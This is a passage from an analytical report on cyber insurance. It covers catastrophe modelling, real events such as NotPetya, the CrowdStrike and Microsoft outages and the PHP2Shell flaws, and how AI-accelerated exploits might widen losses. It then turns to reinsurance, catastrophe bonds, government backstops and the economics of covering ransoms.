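Next, the modeller writes scenarios. CyberCube builds each event from four parts: a threat actor, the techniques it uses, a single point of failure that many companies depend on, and the impacts. In one scenario, a ransomware affiliate might exploit a new flaw in a remote-access tool and encrypt the networks of companies that use it, leaving them offline for ten days. The modeller estimates how likely the event is each year, how many of the tool's users it reaches and how long they take to recover. These estimates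 depend on expert judgement because past events are of little help.

Third, a computer simulates many thousands of possible years. For each year, it randomly selects which events happen and which policyholders they hit, then applies each policy's waiting period, retention and limit to calculate what the insurer pays. A simple example with three events and invented figures shows how this works.

| Event | Yearly chance | Policyholders with claims | Cost to the insurer |
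|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider fails for a week | 10% | 500 | $10m |
| Gang encrypts users of a remote-access tool | 2% | 1,000 | $250m |
| Malware spreads by itself | 0.4% | 2,000 | $500m |

Finally, the insurer finds the loss at a chosen rarity, such as the loss it should expect to reach once in 200 years. It simulates 10,000 years, sorts them from largest loss to smallest, and looks at the 50th. The self-spreading malware strikes in about 40 of those years, which rank highest. The next 20 or so are years in which the gang and the email failure both strike, costing $260 million. The 50th year is one of these, so adding $25 million of ordinary claims gives a 1-in-200 loss of $285 million.

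That figure depends heavily on the chance assigned to the malware. If the modeller had set it at 0.6% instead of 0.4%, the malware would have struck in about 60 years out of 10,000, and the 1-in-200 loss would have been $525 million. With only a few decades of evidence, nobody could tell which chance was right. Real models contain many more events, so their results change more gradually, but those results still depend on guesses about events that have never happened. Currat and colleagues report that different vendors' models may give different results for the same portfolio.

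### Testing the models against real events

Most dependency maps would have been little help in estimating losses from NotPetya. In 2017 its makers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by companies doing business in Ukraine. It then spread through the networks of multinational firms with offices there. An insurer in London or New York had little reason to list M.E.Doc as a single point of failure, and even if it had, the number of M.E.Doc users would have been a poor guide to the damage.

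The event also showed that a model can omit the policies that bear most of the loss. Property policies bore about 85% of the insured losses, so the total was nearly seven times what a perfect simulation of cyber policies alone could have predicted.

The next large test came in July 2024, when the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers with a faulty update. CyberCube's *News & Insights* puts the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. It calls the event the largest yet for policies that explicitly cover cyber risk, but "only a foreshock" of what a cyber catastrophe could cost.

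Munich Re, cited by Currat and colleagues, estimates that the world cyber insurance market collects about $15.3 billion of premium a year, so the CrowdStrike loss was 3% to 10% of a year's premium. The invented $250 million event would cost six years' premium on the $4,167 policies in the earlier example, which is at least 60 times the CrowdStrike loss relative to premium. If an event costing a tenth of a year's premium happened every five years, it would add only about $83 to each policy's expected annual claims.

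Snape's *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing* reports that insurers call CrowdStrike and the recent cloud outages "near misses". Bob Parisi of Munich Re told her, "We haven't had our (Hurricane) Katrina event". The lack of a catastrophe so far is consistent with huge cyber losses being almost impossible, but it fits the invented portfolio almost as well, since that portfolio usually goes ten years without its event. An insurer can use the near misses to check how its model handles outages of a day or two, but it learns much less from them about how likely a catastrophe is.

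#### The November 2026 email outage

Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November 2026 after a faulty change to the company's network, and most users could not reach their mailboxes for nearly 24 hours. Policies that cover such outages usually have a waiting period of eight to 12 hours, so the failure lasted long enough to lead to claims. Estimates of the insured loss came out within days.

| Estimate by | Insured loss |
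|---|---|
| Marsh Re, a reinsurance broker | Minimal |
| CyberCube | Probably under $100m, at most $350m |
| Morningstar DBRS, a rating agency | $300m to $500m |
| Kovrr, a risk-modelling firm | $700m, within a range of $300m to $1.4bn |

Hinton attributes the $700 million estimate to Kovrr, while Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, attributes it to the broker Acrisure. Either way, it is at least seven times CyberCube's most likely figure. Not all of these firms sell catastrophe models, so the table is only a rough guide to how much the vendors disagree. All of the firms were estimating losses from an event that had already happened and whose length they roughly knew. A 1-in-200 loss is harder to estimate because the modeller must also guess how often such events happen.

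Nir Perry, Cyberwrite's chief executive, told Hinton that the share of customers affected explains the gap between low and high estimates. Cyberwrite lists four other conditions for an outage to become an insured loss. The policy must cover unintentional failures at outside suppliers, the outage must outlast the waiting period, the customer must prove it lost income, and the loss must exceed the retention.

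Perry names wholesale distributors that take orders by email as one of the groups likely to lose sales. The distributor would lose about $400,000 of income in a week without sales, or roughly $80,000 a working day. If it lost a full day's sales and a 12-hour waiting period removed half the loss, the remaining $40,000 would be below its $250,000 retention, so the insurer would pay nothing. If both terms applied, the insurer would pay only if the outage lasted more than three and a half working days, and it would pay $110,000 for a five-day outage.

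Varying one feature of a real event in this way is called counterfactual analysis. It shows a pattern that can't be seen in the near misses alone: as an outage lengthens, the insurer's loss stays at zero for days, then climbs quickly for many customers at the same time.

Cyberwrite modeled an extreme outage in which every Exchange Online user in its sample lost all its income for 24 hours, and estimated a business-interruption loss of $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion. Insurers would pay about a tenth of that, $740 million to $850 million, after accounting for policy terms and how many companies buy cover. Companies with revenue of $1 billion or more made up 4% of the users but over 70% of the loss. An insurer of large firms should therefore worry more about which customers an outage hits than about how many.

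#### The October 2026 PHP flaws

The PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell looked like the shared weakness that insurers fear. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, and the flaws let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, four days after Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws, and attempts soon reached the millions. In *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*, Jones (2026) reported fears that a systemic event could bring billions of dollars in claims, more than current risk models allow for.

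By 4 November few claims had arrived. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, explained that an attacker can crash a server in an afternoon but needs weeks or months to take control of one. Websites also run dozens of versions of PHP, and an exploit tailored to one version fails on others. Even after a successful break-in, the claim comes weeks later, when the gang sends its demand. CyberCube expects a long series of losses rather than one catastrophe.

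Cueto (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers* that Marsh Re attributed some early losses to precautionary shutdowns rather than breaches. Whether a policy pays when a company takes its own website offline depends on the policy's wording. A model that includes only encryption and theft would omit these losses.

A slow series of claims can still do serious harm, because 1,000 claims from software flaws would cost the insurer as much over twelve months as in one week. A dependency map that put PHP at 70% of websites would overstate the reach of any single attack, because no one exploit works on all of those sites. AI could weaken that protection by making exploits faster to build. The training company OffSec says researchers at Wiz used AI to build an exploit in a week, when the same work once took a top team months.

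### How models allow for AI

CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks become easier to launch or criminals become bolder. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that Mythos may have caused both. More frequent events can greatly increase rare losses. In the three-event model, doubling the chance of every event would raise the chance of the malware event from 0.4% to 0.8% and the 1-in-200 loss from $285 million to $525 million.

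CyberCube also estimates a 25% chance that a year's loss ratio will come out 10 points worse than planned, a 10% chance that it will be 20 points worse, and a low-single-digit chance that it will be 30 points worse. By interpolation, a market that had planned for 2025's 53% and breaks even at 70% would have about a one-in-seven chance of losing money in a given year. CyberCube gave these figures before the October surge, and further price cuts would raise the chance of a loss.

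CyberCube cites 2019 as a precedent, when claims climbed after the discovery of BlueKeep, a flaw in Windows' remote-access software, and the spread of ransomware-as-a-service. CyberCube says US loss ratios rose by 30 points on average, and that the industry recognized this only when annual results came out in early 2020. Better criminal tools, rather than a single event, raised every policyholder's risk at the same time. AI-amplified extortion could be the same kind of shock. A 42% rise in frequency, the figure for an underwriter who shares Henderson's view, would cost the invented portfolio $10.5 million, a far smaller but far more likely loss than the $250 million event.

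Xavier Marguinaud of Tokio Marine HCC told Snape that his company does not calibrate its models for AI and has no need to, because AI mostly speeds up or scales existing techniques instead of creating new causes of loss. The evidence from 2026 supports his description, since most of the techniques in published AI-run attacks were familiar. His conclusion that the models need no calibration for AI is sound for an attack that starts with one stolen password.

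Attackers who exploit a shared flaw faster can reach more companies, even with an old technique. The median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to fix half of its known exploited flaws. If companies fix any particular flaw at that pace, 95% of them are still vulnerable after one week and 62% after two months. A gang that cut the time it needs to build an exploit from two months to a week would therefore find about 50% more companies still vulnerable. In the earlier example, reaching 50% more companies adds $1,250 per policy, while making the event 50% more likely adds $250.

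Defenders can undo this with the same tools. If AI cut the time companies take to fix half their flaws from 87 days to 10, the share still vulnerable after a week would fall back to 62%. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that costs may favour attackers, and that the effect on systemic risk depends on who has access to the best tools and on computing power and incentives.

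Policy terms already reflect patching speed, but they suit slower attacks. One Chubb endorsement gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw. At the pace Moody's reports, 70% of companies would still be vulnerable when that period ended. The endorsement offers the insurer little protection if criminals attack in the first week.

AI may also produce events that the four-part recipe cannot describe. Currat and colleagues warn that existing tools may not account for one AI model finding and exploiting thousands of flaws at once. They report that Mythos Preview built working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts. A gang with such a tool could attack many products in the same week. Spreading its business across users of rival products would then give an insurer little protection.

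Laux and colleagues add that AI services are becoming single points of failure. An outage at Anthropic or another model maker could interrupt thousands of businesses, much as the email outage did. Their point about code matters more for extortion. If programmers' AI assistants keep choosing the same libraries, a flaw in one library would give criminals a way into more companies.

The Casualty Actuarial Society, in an article on Mythos, suggests that actuaries revisit the frequency assumptions in catastrophe models, particularly for failures at large cloud providers. That would be a sensible start, but the insurer also needs to estimate how many policyholders one event would hit, which affects its capital much more than frequency does.

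### Why a thousand victims need not mean many ransoms

The Clop gang (CL0P in Coveware's spelling) has spent five years extorting the users of one product at a time. It buys or finds an unknown flaw in software that companies use to store or send files, steals as much data as it can before anyone notices, and then demands money from each company separately, without encrypting anything. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) uses the firm's own cases to estimate how many victims paid in each campaign.

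| Product attacked | Year | Organizations affected | Payment rate | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100 to 150 | Close to 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | No payments seen | About 0 |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | No estimate | Among the lowest | Few |

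The MOVEit campaign hit about 20 times as many organizations as the GoAnywhere campaign a few months earlier, but only two or three times as many paid a ransom. A model that applied GoAnywhere's 20% payment rate to MOVEit's 2,500 victims would have predicted 500 ransom payments, about eight times the actual number.

Coveware considers several reasons why few victims paid. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what the gang had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Neither reason applies to the Oracle campaign, in which victims generally could not tell what they had lost and the data was often valuable, yet few of them even replied. Coveware concludes that companies have learned that paying doesn't remove the duty to notify customers or make lawsuits much less likely, and that the gang may keep the data and demand money again.

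Other gangs that copied Clop had similar results, though the payments to ShinyHunters in 2026 suggest that some victims will still pay a great deal to protect customers' personal details.

An insurer can lose heavily on a campaign that brings few ransoms. If a gang steals data from 1,000 policyholders, each with the distributor's $500,000 sublimit, and 2.5% of them pay, the ransoms cost the insurer at most $12.5 million. At a 20% payment rate they would cost up to $100 million. But if each victim also spends $100,000 above its retention on lawyers, investigators and notices, the insurer would owe another $100 million whether or not anyone pays a ransom, plus the cost of any lawsuits.

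Low payment rates protect insurers partly by making campaigns unprofitable. According to Coveware, the flaw behind the Accellion campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. If a new campaign hit 300 companies and 1% of them paid $300,000 each, the gang would collect $900,000. That would be a poor return on a $500,000 exploit and months of work, but a good one if an AI model found the flaw for $20,000. Cheaper exploits could therefore lead to more campaigns even if payment rates stay low.

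Coveware expects gangs to return to encryption because it gives victims a stronger reason to pay. To encrypt a company's systems, attackers normally have to break into its network and move through it, which takes skilled labour for every victim. The need for that labour has been one of the limits on mass ransomware, and AI agents can supply it. A campaign that reached as many victims as Clop's and also encrypted their systems would look much like the hypothetical $250 million event.

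### Signs that AI has widened an event's reach

The best measure of an attack's reach is the share of exposed companies it hits, because a rising count of monthly claims could mean that gangs are running either more campaigns or bigger ones. Suppose 2,000 of an insurer's customers ran a vulnerable product in 2024 and attackers hit 40 of them, or 2%, within 30 days. If attackers hit 200 of the 2,000 customers exposed to a similar flaw in 2027, reach has grown fivefold. An insurer that scans its customers, as Coalition does, knows how many were exposed. It would need to compare several flaws from each period, because some are easier to exploit than others.

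Henriques explains the quiet after the PHP flaws by saying that an exploit for one version fails on the next, which gives a second test. If one gang took control of servers running dozens of versions within days, that obstacle would be gone, and AI would be the most likely reason. In late October, CyberCube's William Altman said that most of the exploit code in circulation did not work.

Claims records can also show clustering. When claims are independent, the variance of the monthly count roughly equals its average. If claims arrive in groups of five, the variance is five times the average. A general rise and fall in attacks would also raise the variance, so to tell the two apart the insurer has to record which product or supplier each attack came through. Böhme and Kataria estimated correlation from honeynets, which are networks of decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Decoys do not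 improve their security, so changes in the attacks they record come from the attackers.

A fourth sign would be the same gang attacking unrelated products in the same week. That would suggest an insurer can no longer limit an event's reach by spreading its business across users of different software.

The evidence so far points more towards a rise in the number of attacks than towards attacks that each hit more companies. Beazley's growth in ransomware came mostly through exposed services, where a shared flaw would show up, but counting attacks by way of entry doesn't show how many victims ran the same product. The PHP flaws had led to few claims two weeks after the fixes, and Clop named only about 71 companies in its Windchill campaign.

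The distributor's insurer could run the first test now by counting the claims since 17 October that began on a PHP server and using its scans to count the customers that run one. If 3,000 customers ran one and none had made such a claim, the share of them hit so far would probably be below 0.1%, compared with 10% of all policyholders in the invented event. Coalition expects these claims to lag the exploits by weeks, so the insurer should count again in the new year.

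## Finding capital for the largest losses

The insurer with 10,000 policies owes $275 million in a year when a gang's mass attack reaches a tenth of its customers. That total includes $25 million for ordinary claims, and the insurer has collected only $41.7 million in premiums. Holding the capital for such a year on its own would add $2,000 to the cost of each policy, so the insurer has good reason to have others bear part of the loss. Lower limits and exclusions leave that part with customers, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds move it to other companies and to investors, and a government backstop would move it to taxpayers.

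### Lower caps for widespread events

Cutting every limit would drive away customers who mainly want cover for an ordinary attack. Some insurers instead set a lower cap that applies only when one cause hits many companies. Currat and colleagues cite a Chubb endorsement for widespread events. If the insurer with 10,000 policies capped such claims at $100,000 each, the mass attack would cost it at most $100 million, and its customers would bear the other $150 million.

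The insurer loses little by imposing the cap until customers compare quotes and find a rival offering the full limit. The cap also makes a company's cover depend on whether other firms were attacked. With a $500,000 cap on widespread events, the distributor would collect $500,000 instead of $3 million if the same flaw had let criminals into hundreds of other firms. Nobody may know that for months, and the distributor and its insurer would have opposing financial interests in the answer.

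Very large companies also face a limit on how much cover they can buy, which one of Currat and colleagues' sources put at about $750 million. UnitedHealth, the US health group, estimated the cost of a 2024 attack at $2.87 billion.

### Excluding war, hostile states and infrastructure

Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many specialist insurers sell cover, tells its members to exclude war losses from their cyber policies. They must also exclude state-backed attacks outside a war if those attacks seriously impair a country's ability to function. A gang with ties to an intelligence service would rarely do that much damage, so most extortion should stay covered.

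An insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that the exclusion applies, which here means proving who attacked. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that an older war exclusion did not excuse insurers from paying the drug company Merck for its NotPetya losses. AI may make proof harder, because investigators identify attackers partly by their tools and habits, and a spy agency and a gang using the same AI model could leave similar traces.

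Infrastructure exclusions may matter more to an ordinary policyholder than war exclusions. Policies often exclude failures of power grids or undersea cables, and they normally pay for a power cut only if a cyber incident in the policyholder's own systems caused it. Oli Brew of the broker Lockton Re told Global Reinsurance (2026) that many of these clauses are at least ten years old and don't say precisely which components they exclude. If criminals encrypted a telephone company's network and a distributor couldn't take orders for a week, the distributor's insurer could argue that the network is infrastructure, even though no state was involved. Brew thinks the market's attention to war has distracted it from such cases.

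Exclusions make some companies trust insurers less. In a Munich Re survey of companies, 19% of respondents cited lack of trust as a reason for not buying cyber insurance. Some insurers now sell the excluded cover separately. *Cyber reinsurance buyers willing to explore higher cessions at Jan 1 renewals* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports that Canopius offers a cyber war policy and that Anthony Cordonnier of the broker Marsh Re sees more war cover coming to market.

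### Removing silent cover

Property insurers paid most of the NotPetya claims, and exclusions in cyber policies did not protect them. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The market wrote standard clauses that exclude cyber causes from property policies, and regulators in several countries also pressed insurers to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses.

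The change reduced silent cover but did not eliminate it. In the Bank of England's 2022 insurance stress test, silent cover produced about 7% of insurers' gross losses in each cyber scenario, far less than in its 2019 test. Bermuda's regulator still found some silent exposure at half of the insurance groups it supervises.

Since insurers removed silent cover, a factory whose furnace overheats after a hack may find that its property policy excludes the cause and its cyber policy excludes the physical damage. Insurers have created a separate product, cyber physical damage cover, to fill this gap. A company that doesn't buy it bears the loss itself.

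### Sharing the loss with reinsurers

In proportional reinsurance, which insurers call a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of every premium and pays the same percentage of every claim. In excess-of-loss reinsurance, the reinsurer charges a set price and pays only the part of a loss above a stated amount, the attachment point, up to a maximum. A stop-loss works the same way but applies to the total of a year's claims.

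Cyber insurers rely unusually heavily on quota shares. The average share passed on under quota shares in force in July 2026 was 47.1%, according to Howden Re's *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026). Pain's *Catalysing cyber risk transfer to capital markets* (2024) reports that insurers in older lines such as property pass on 10% to 15% of premiums.

If the insurer with 10,000 policies passes half of its premiums and claims to a reinsurer, the reinsurer receives $20.8 million and returns part of it as a commission for the cost of finding and serving customers. Howden Re found that most commissions had reached the mid-30% range by January 2026. With a 35% commission and running costs of 30% of premium, the insurer's profit in an ordinary year falls from $4.2 million to $3.1 million. In the year of the mass attack, it pays $137.5 million in claims instead of $275 million.

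That protection is very cheap, at the reinsurer's expense. The reinsurer earns about $1 million in an ordinary year and pays an extra $125 million when the event happens, so it breaks even only if the event comes once in 120 years, but the example assumes once in 50. The insurer's $4,167 price did not allow for the event, so a reinsurer that takes half of that price is underpaid too.

Suppose the insurer instead buys $100 million of cover for the year's losses above the first $100 million. In a $275 million year, it pays the first $100 million, the reinsurer pays the second, and the insurer pays the remaining $75 million, for a total of $175 million. If the event reaches twice as many policyholders, the year's losses are $525 million and the insurer pays $425 million. The insurer pays all of the extra $250 million because the cover has already run out.

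| Arrangement | Insurer pays in a $275m year | Insurer pays in a $525m year | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $275m | $525m | Nobody |
| $100,000 cap on widespread events | $125m | $225m | Customers |
| Half the business passed to a reinsurer | $137.5m | $262.5m | Reinsurer |
| $100m of cover above the first $100m | $175m | $425m | Reinsurer |

In July 2026 the average stop-loss cost 7.23% of the maximum it could pay, according to Howden Re. At that rate the $100 million of cover would cost $7.2 million a year. If the insurer kept this part of the risk, it would need $8 million a year to pay the investors who supply the capital, plus $2 million a year for expected losses from the event. Reinsurers can charge less because the same capital also backs hurricane and earthquake risks, which seldom strike at the same time. The comparison is rough because the average price covers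 portfolios with different risks.

Excess-of-loss cover does not pay for the more likely AI loss, a general rise in ordinary claims. Even the 42% rise from Henderson would take those claims only to $35.5 million, far below the attachment point. A quota share would pay half of them, but at a 35% commission the reinsurer would lose about $4.2 million. To break even, it would have to cut the commission to about 15% at the next renewal, so a quota share protects the insurer from a lasting rise in attacks only until then.

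Reinsurers might also struggle to pay. The five largest collected 62% of cyber reinsurance premiums in 2025, and S&P Global Ratings notes that reinsurers pass only a limited part of the risk on to others. If a mass attack hit many insurers, they would all claim on the same few reinsurers.

### Selling a catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond is a security whose investors lose money if a defined large insured loss occurs. Investors pay the whole sum at the start, so the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether they can pay later. In December 2025, the insurer Beazley sold the largest cyber bond so far. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in a trade publication's directory of such deals, gives its terms.

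A Bermuda company called PoleStar Re sold $300 million of notes and holds the money as collateral until the end of 2028. Investors receive a yearly payment, called a spread, for taking the risk. If a single cyber event costs Beazley more than $500 million, PoleStar Re starts paying Beazley out of the collateral. The table shows the layers and modelled losses at launch, and the final sizes and spreads.

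| Notes | Size | Pay for losses from | Up to | Expected loss a year | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class C | $60m | $500m | $600m | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Class B | $100m | $600m | $1.0bn | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Class A | $140m | $1.0bn | $1.4bn | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |

If one event cost Beazley $800 million, the Class C investors would lose everything. Class B covers a quarter of its layer, so its investors would lose a quarter of $200 million, or $50 million. Class A would lose nothing. Beazley would collect $110 million and need other reinsurance, or its own capital, for the remaining $690 million. Beazley pays about $25 million a year for this protection, and the notes' modeled average payout is $3.7 million a year.

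PoleStar Re bonds pay according to Beazley's own losses, which is called an indemnity trigger. This suits the insurer's needs, but cyber claims can take years to settle, and investors' money stays locked up until they do. Other bonds use an outside measure. A 2023 Swiss Re bond used an estimate of the whole industry's loss by the data firm PERILS. Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bonds pay according to how long major US cloud regions are down. Outages are quick to measure, but a gang could encrypt a thousand companies without causing one, and the bonds would pay nothing.

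#### Issuance and what investors earn

Insurers sold $450 million of cyber bonds in the last quarter of 2025, the most in any quarter, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, citing AM Best, reports that the amount outstanding in the main format, which large investors can trade, rose from $785 million to $1.235 billion over the year. Hinton cites an NAIC figure of more than $1.3 billion "placed" in 2025, which is probably the total outstanding.

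Four two-year bonds from late 2023, worth $415 million of that total, came due around the turn of the year. If all were repaid on time, about $820 million remained. By mid-July 2026 insurers had completed only one new deal, a $35 million Cumulus Re bond, and S&P Global Ratings notes that AXIS and Swiss Re had not renewed theirs. On 23 November Beazley returned to the market, seeking at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The spread on its new bond should be the first public sign of how the October surge changed investors' view of the risk.

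S&P Global Ratings attributes the quiet year mainly to cheap reinsurance, and the example supports this. A $100 million bond for the insurer with 10,000 policies would have an expected loss of 2% a year, close to that of Class C, so it would cost about $10.5 million a year. Reinsurance at the average stop-loss price would cost $7.2 million, and holding the capital would cost $10 million including expected losses.

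Cyber catastrophe bonds have become cheaper for insurers. Beazley's three bonds sold in 2023 and 2024 paid investors an average of 10.7 times expected loss, compared with 6.8 times for the latest bond. Gallagher Securities, which arranged the latest bond, says investors no longer demand extra payment for taking on a new kind of risk. AM Best disagrees, and the comparison with property catastrophe bonds supports its view, since those paid an average of about three times expected loss in 2025.

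The remaining gap may compensate investors for doubt about the models. If AI had doubled the chance of a large event since the modellers did their work, Class C's expected loss would be 4.1% a year and its investors would be earning 2.6 times that, a lower multiple than the average property bond pays.

Most cyber bonds cover single extreme events, because investors don't want to pay for a steady accumulation of smaller ones. The exception is Chubb's $150 million bond from late 2025, which covers a year's total losses and pays investors a spread of 8.5%, according to Artemis. This design suits AI-amplified extortion better, because nobody has to decide whether attacks on five products in one month were one event or five.

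Pain's interviews with people in the market suggest that a cyber attack large enough to trigger a bond could also push down share prices. Investors would then lose on both at once, a further weakness that hurricane bonds rarely have.

### What reinsurers want in January 2027

Many reinsurance contracts begin on 1 January, and negotiations are under way. Cordonnier told Musselwhite that cyber programmes face much more scrutiny of their attachment points, limits and reinstatements (rights to use the cover again after a loss). He expects event definitions to get closer attention because AI could make claims cluster.

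How a reinsurance contract defines an event can determine whether the reinsurer pays anything. Suppose criminals exploit one flaw over nine months, costing an insurer $100 million, and its excess-of-loss cover pays for losses above $50 million per event. If the contract treats the flaw as a single event, the reinsurer pays $50 million. If it treats each month's claims as a separate event, each costs about $11 million and the reinsurer pays nothing. The PHP flaws could raise this question in practice because their claims are expected to arrive slowly.

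Reinsurers are in a weak position to raise prices. At the mid-2026 renewals, stop-loss prices fell by an average of almost 20% after allowing for changes in exposure, according to Howden Re. Daniel Carr of the reinsurer Ariel Re told Global Reinsurance that so much money is available that reinsurers are unlikely to charge more for emerging risks. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* forecasts continued pressure on prices through 2027 and growing pressure on reinsurers to loosen terms.

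Demand for reinsurance may be changing first. Howden Re and Cordonnier both see some insurers considering larger quota shares, after several years of passing less of their business to reinsurers. Worry about a general rise in attacks could explain this, though neither gives it as the reason. Coalition Re, Coalition's reinsurance arm, said in September that worries about AI had not yet led to much more spending on reinsurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI uncertainty isn’t fuelling cyber reinsurance demand just yet* (2026).

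All of these views predate the October surge. On 25 November, Hannover Re board member Sven Althoff said that renewals were running late and that talks were still mostly about price (Evans, 2026, *Reinsurance renewals running later than usual, focus remains largely on price*). He was speaking about reinsurance in general, so cyber talks may differ.

### A government backstop

The usual model for a state backstop is the US terrorism insurance programme. After the attacks of September 2001, many reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government shares the largest losses. An insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. If industry losses exceed $200 million, the government then pays 80% of the rest. Total payments under the programme stop at $100 billion a year. The government charges nothing in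 advance but can recover money through a surcharge on policyholders.

On those terms, the insurer with 10,000 policies would pay the first $8.3 million of the $250 million event and a fifth of the remainder, or about $57 million, and the government would pay the other $193 million. The programme can already cover cyber policies, but only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism, which requires an intent to coerce the public or influence the government. An extortionist who wants money doesn't meet that test, and the Treasury has never certified any attack.

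Supporters of a cyber backstop argue that the worst losses are too big for private capital. Pain cites a 2024 CyberCube estimate that, even if the market grew fairly slowly, insurers would need $121 billion to carry a 1-in-250-year US loss, about five times what they had. A government can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over decades. It may also end up paying without having planned to. Britain guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after an attack in 2025, and it had collected no premium.

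Opponents of public cover can point out that reinsurers are cutting prices and insurers barely use catastrophe bonds, which suggests that capital is not scarce. Free public cover would also give insurers less reason to avoid concentrating their exposure on one supplier, and software makers less reason to fix flaws. And because insurance covers only about 1% of cyber losses, a scheme that reimbursed insurers would leave most victims without help.

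The two sides are partly talking about different losses. Private capital is plentiful for the risks that insurers cover, including most criminal extortion, but scarce for the state-backed attacks and infrastructure failures that they exclude. Currat and colleagues suggest that public-private pools may be necessary for the excluded losses. The case for a backstop is therefore much stronger for a crippled power grid than for a wave of AI-run extortion, unless that wave is large enough to make reinsurers withdraw as they did after 2001.

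Neither the United States nor the European Union has made much progress towards a government backstop for cyber losses. In its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration promised to study a backstop for catastrophic cyber events. The Treasury consulted insurers, but the administration left office in January 2025 without proposing a scheme. In December 2024 the European Central Bank and the EU's insurance regulator proposed a European reinsurance scheme for natural catastrophes, which would not cover cyber attacks. Britain's terrorism pool, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018, but this cover would not help a company whose data criminals had locked or stolen.

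Any scheme that covered extortion would have to settle whether the government may reimburse ransoms. If the government reimbursed them, taxpayers would be funding the gangs it is trying to shut down. Otherwise, insurers would still have to decide whether to pay ransoms with their own money.

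## Deciding whether to cover ransoms

Most cyber insurers already cover ransom payments. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for RUSI, cites a 2020 review of 35 standalone cyber policies, all of which covered extortion in some form. Police officers and policymakers told the researchers that such cover encourages victims to pay, while insurers said they approve payments only as a last resort. The distributor's underwriter has to choose between these views when writing the policy, because the ransom clause must be in place before any gang makes a demand.

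### Two views of ransom cover

Critics of covering ransoms first point to moral hazard. An insured company bears only part of a ransom, so it has less reason to refuse or to haggle. Small companies often have policy limits far above their cash reserves, so insurance can let them pay ransoms they otherwise couldn't afford.

The insurer may also want the customer to pay, because a long shutdown can cost more than the ransom. One broker told MacColl and colleagues that when a client refuses, "quite often it can cost us a lot more money". After an attack on Lake City, Florida, in 2019, a city spokesperson said the insurer had decided to pay. Someone involved in the response told the researchers that the spokesperson was mistaken, and that the advice came from an outside lawyer on a crowded call.

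Criminals also look for policies. In a training manual that surfaced in 2021, the Conti gang told its affiliates to search victims' files for words such as "insurance" and "underwriting". A member of another gang, REvil, called insured companies "one of the tastiest morsels".

Defenders of cover reply that insurers make it possible for victims to refuse to pay. Insurers rarely sell ransomware cover to a company without off-site backups, and they supply specialists who may find another way to recover the files. Cover for lost income lets a company stay closed for longer without running out of money. A director at a recovery firm that has managed hundreds of negotiations says victims are less likely to pay if they can put off the decision for even a few days.

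Insurers that reimburse ransoms also want them to be small. Some claims handlers now follow negotiations closely and approve a payment only after the demand has come down. The LockBit gang complained in its ransom note about "sneaky" insurers that disrupt negotiations by never paying the maximum in the contract.

### When paying costs less

Leaving law and conscience aside, a company pays if:

ransom + remaining loss after paying < loss without paying

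Suppose a gang has locked the distributor's servers and will accept $800,000 for the decryption key. With the key, the distributor would be offline for two weeks, lose $800,000 of income and spend $200,000 on rebuilding. Without it, the distributor would be offline for four weeks, lose $1.6 million and spend $500,000 on rebuilding. Paying costs $1.8 million in total and refusing costs $2.1 million, so an uninsured distributor pays. It would pay up to $1.1 million, the amount by which the key reduces its other losses.

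The table shows the costs the distributor itself bears under different kinds of cover. It leaves out any lawsuits and the investigation, which uses up the retention whether or not the distributor pays the ransom.

| Cover | Distributor's cost if it pays | Distributor's cost if it refuses | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8m | $2.1m | $1.1m |
| Ransom only, up to $500,000 | $1.3m | $2.1m | $1.6m |
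| Lost income and rebuilding only | $0.8m | $0 | $0 |
| Both | $0.3m | $0 | $0.5m |

Ransom cover alone raises the maximum ransom the distributor would pay by exactly the amount of the sublimit. Cover for lost income and rebuilding has a larger effect because it changes the distributor's decision from paying to refusing. With both, the distributor refuses the $800,000 demand but would have no financial reason to refuse one of $500,000, and a gang that had read the policy would know to ask for the lower figure.

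The distributor's refusal to pay depends on how much of the loss from a shutdown the policy covers. Suppose two more weeks offline would also drive away customers worth $400,000, and the policy doesn't cover that loss. The distributor with both kinds of cover would then pay, because $300,000 is less than $400,000.

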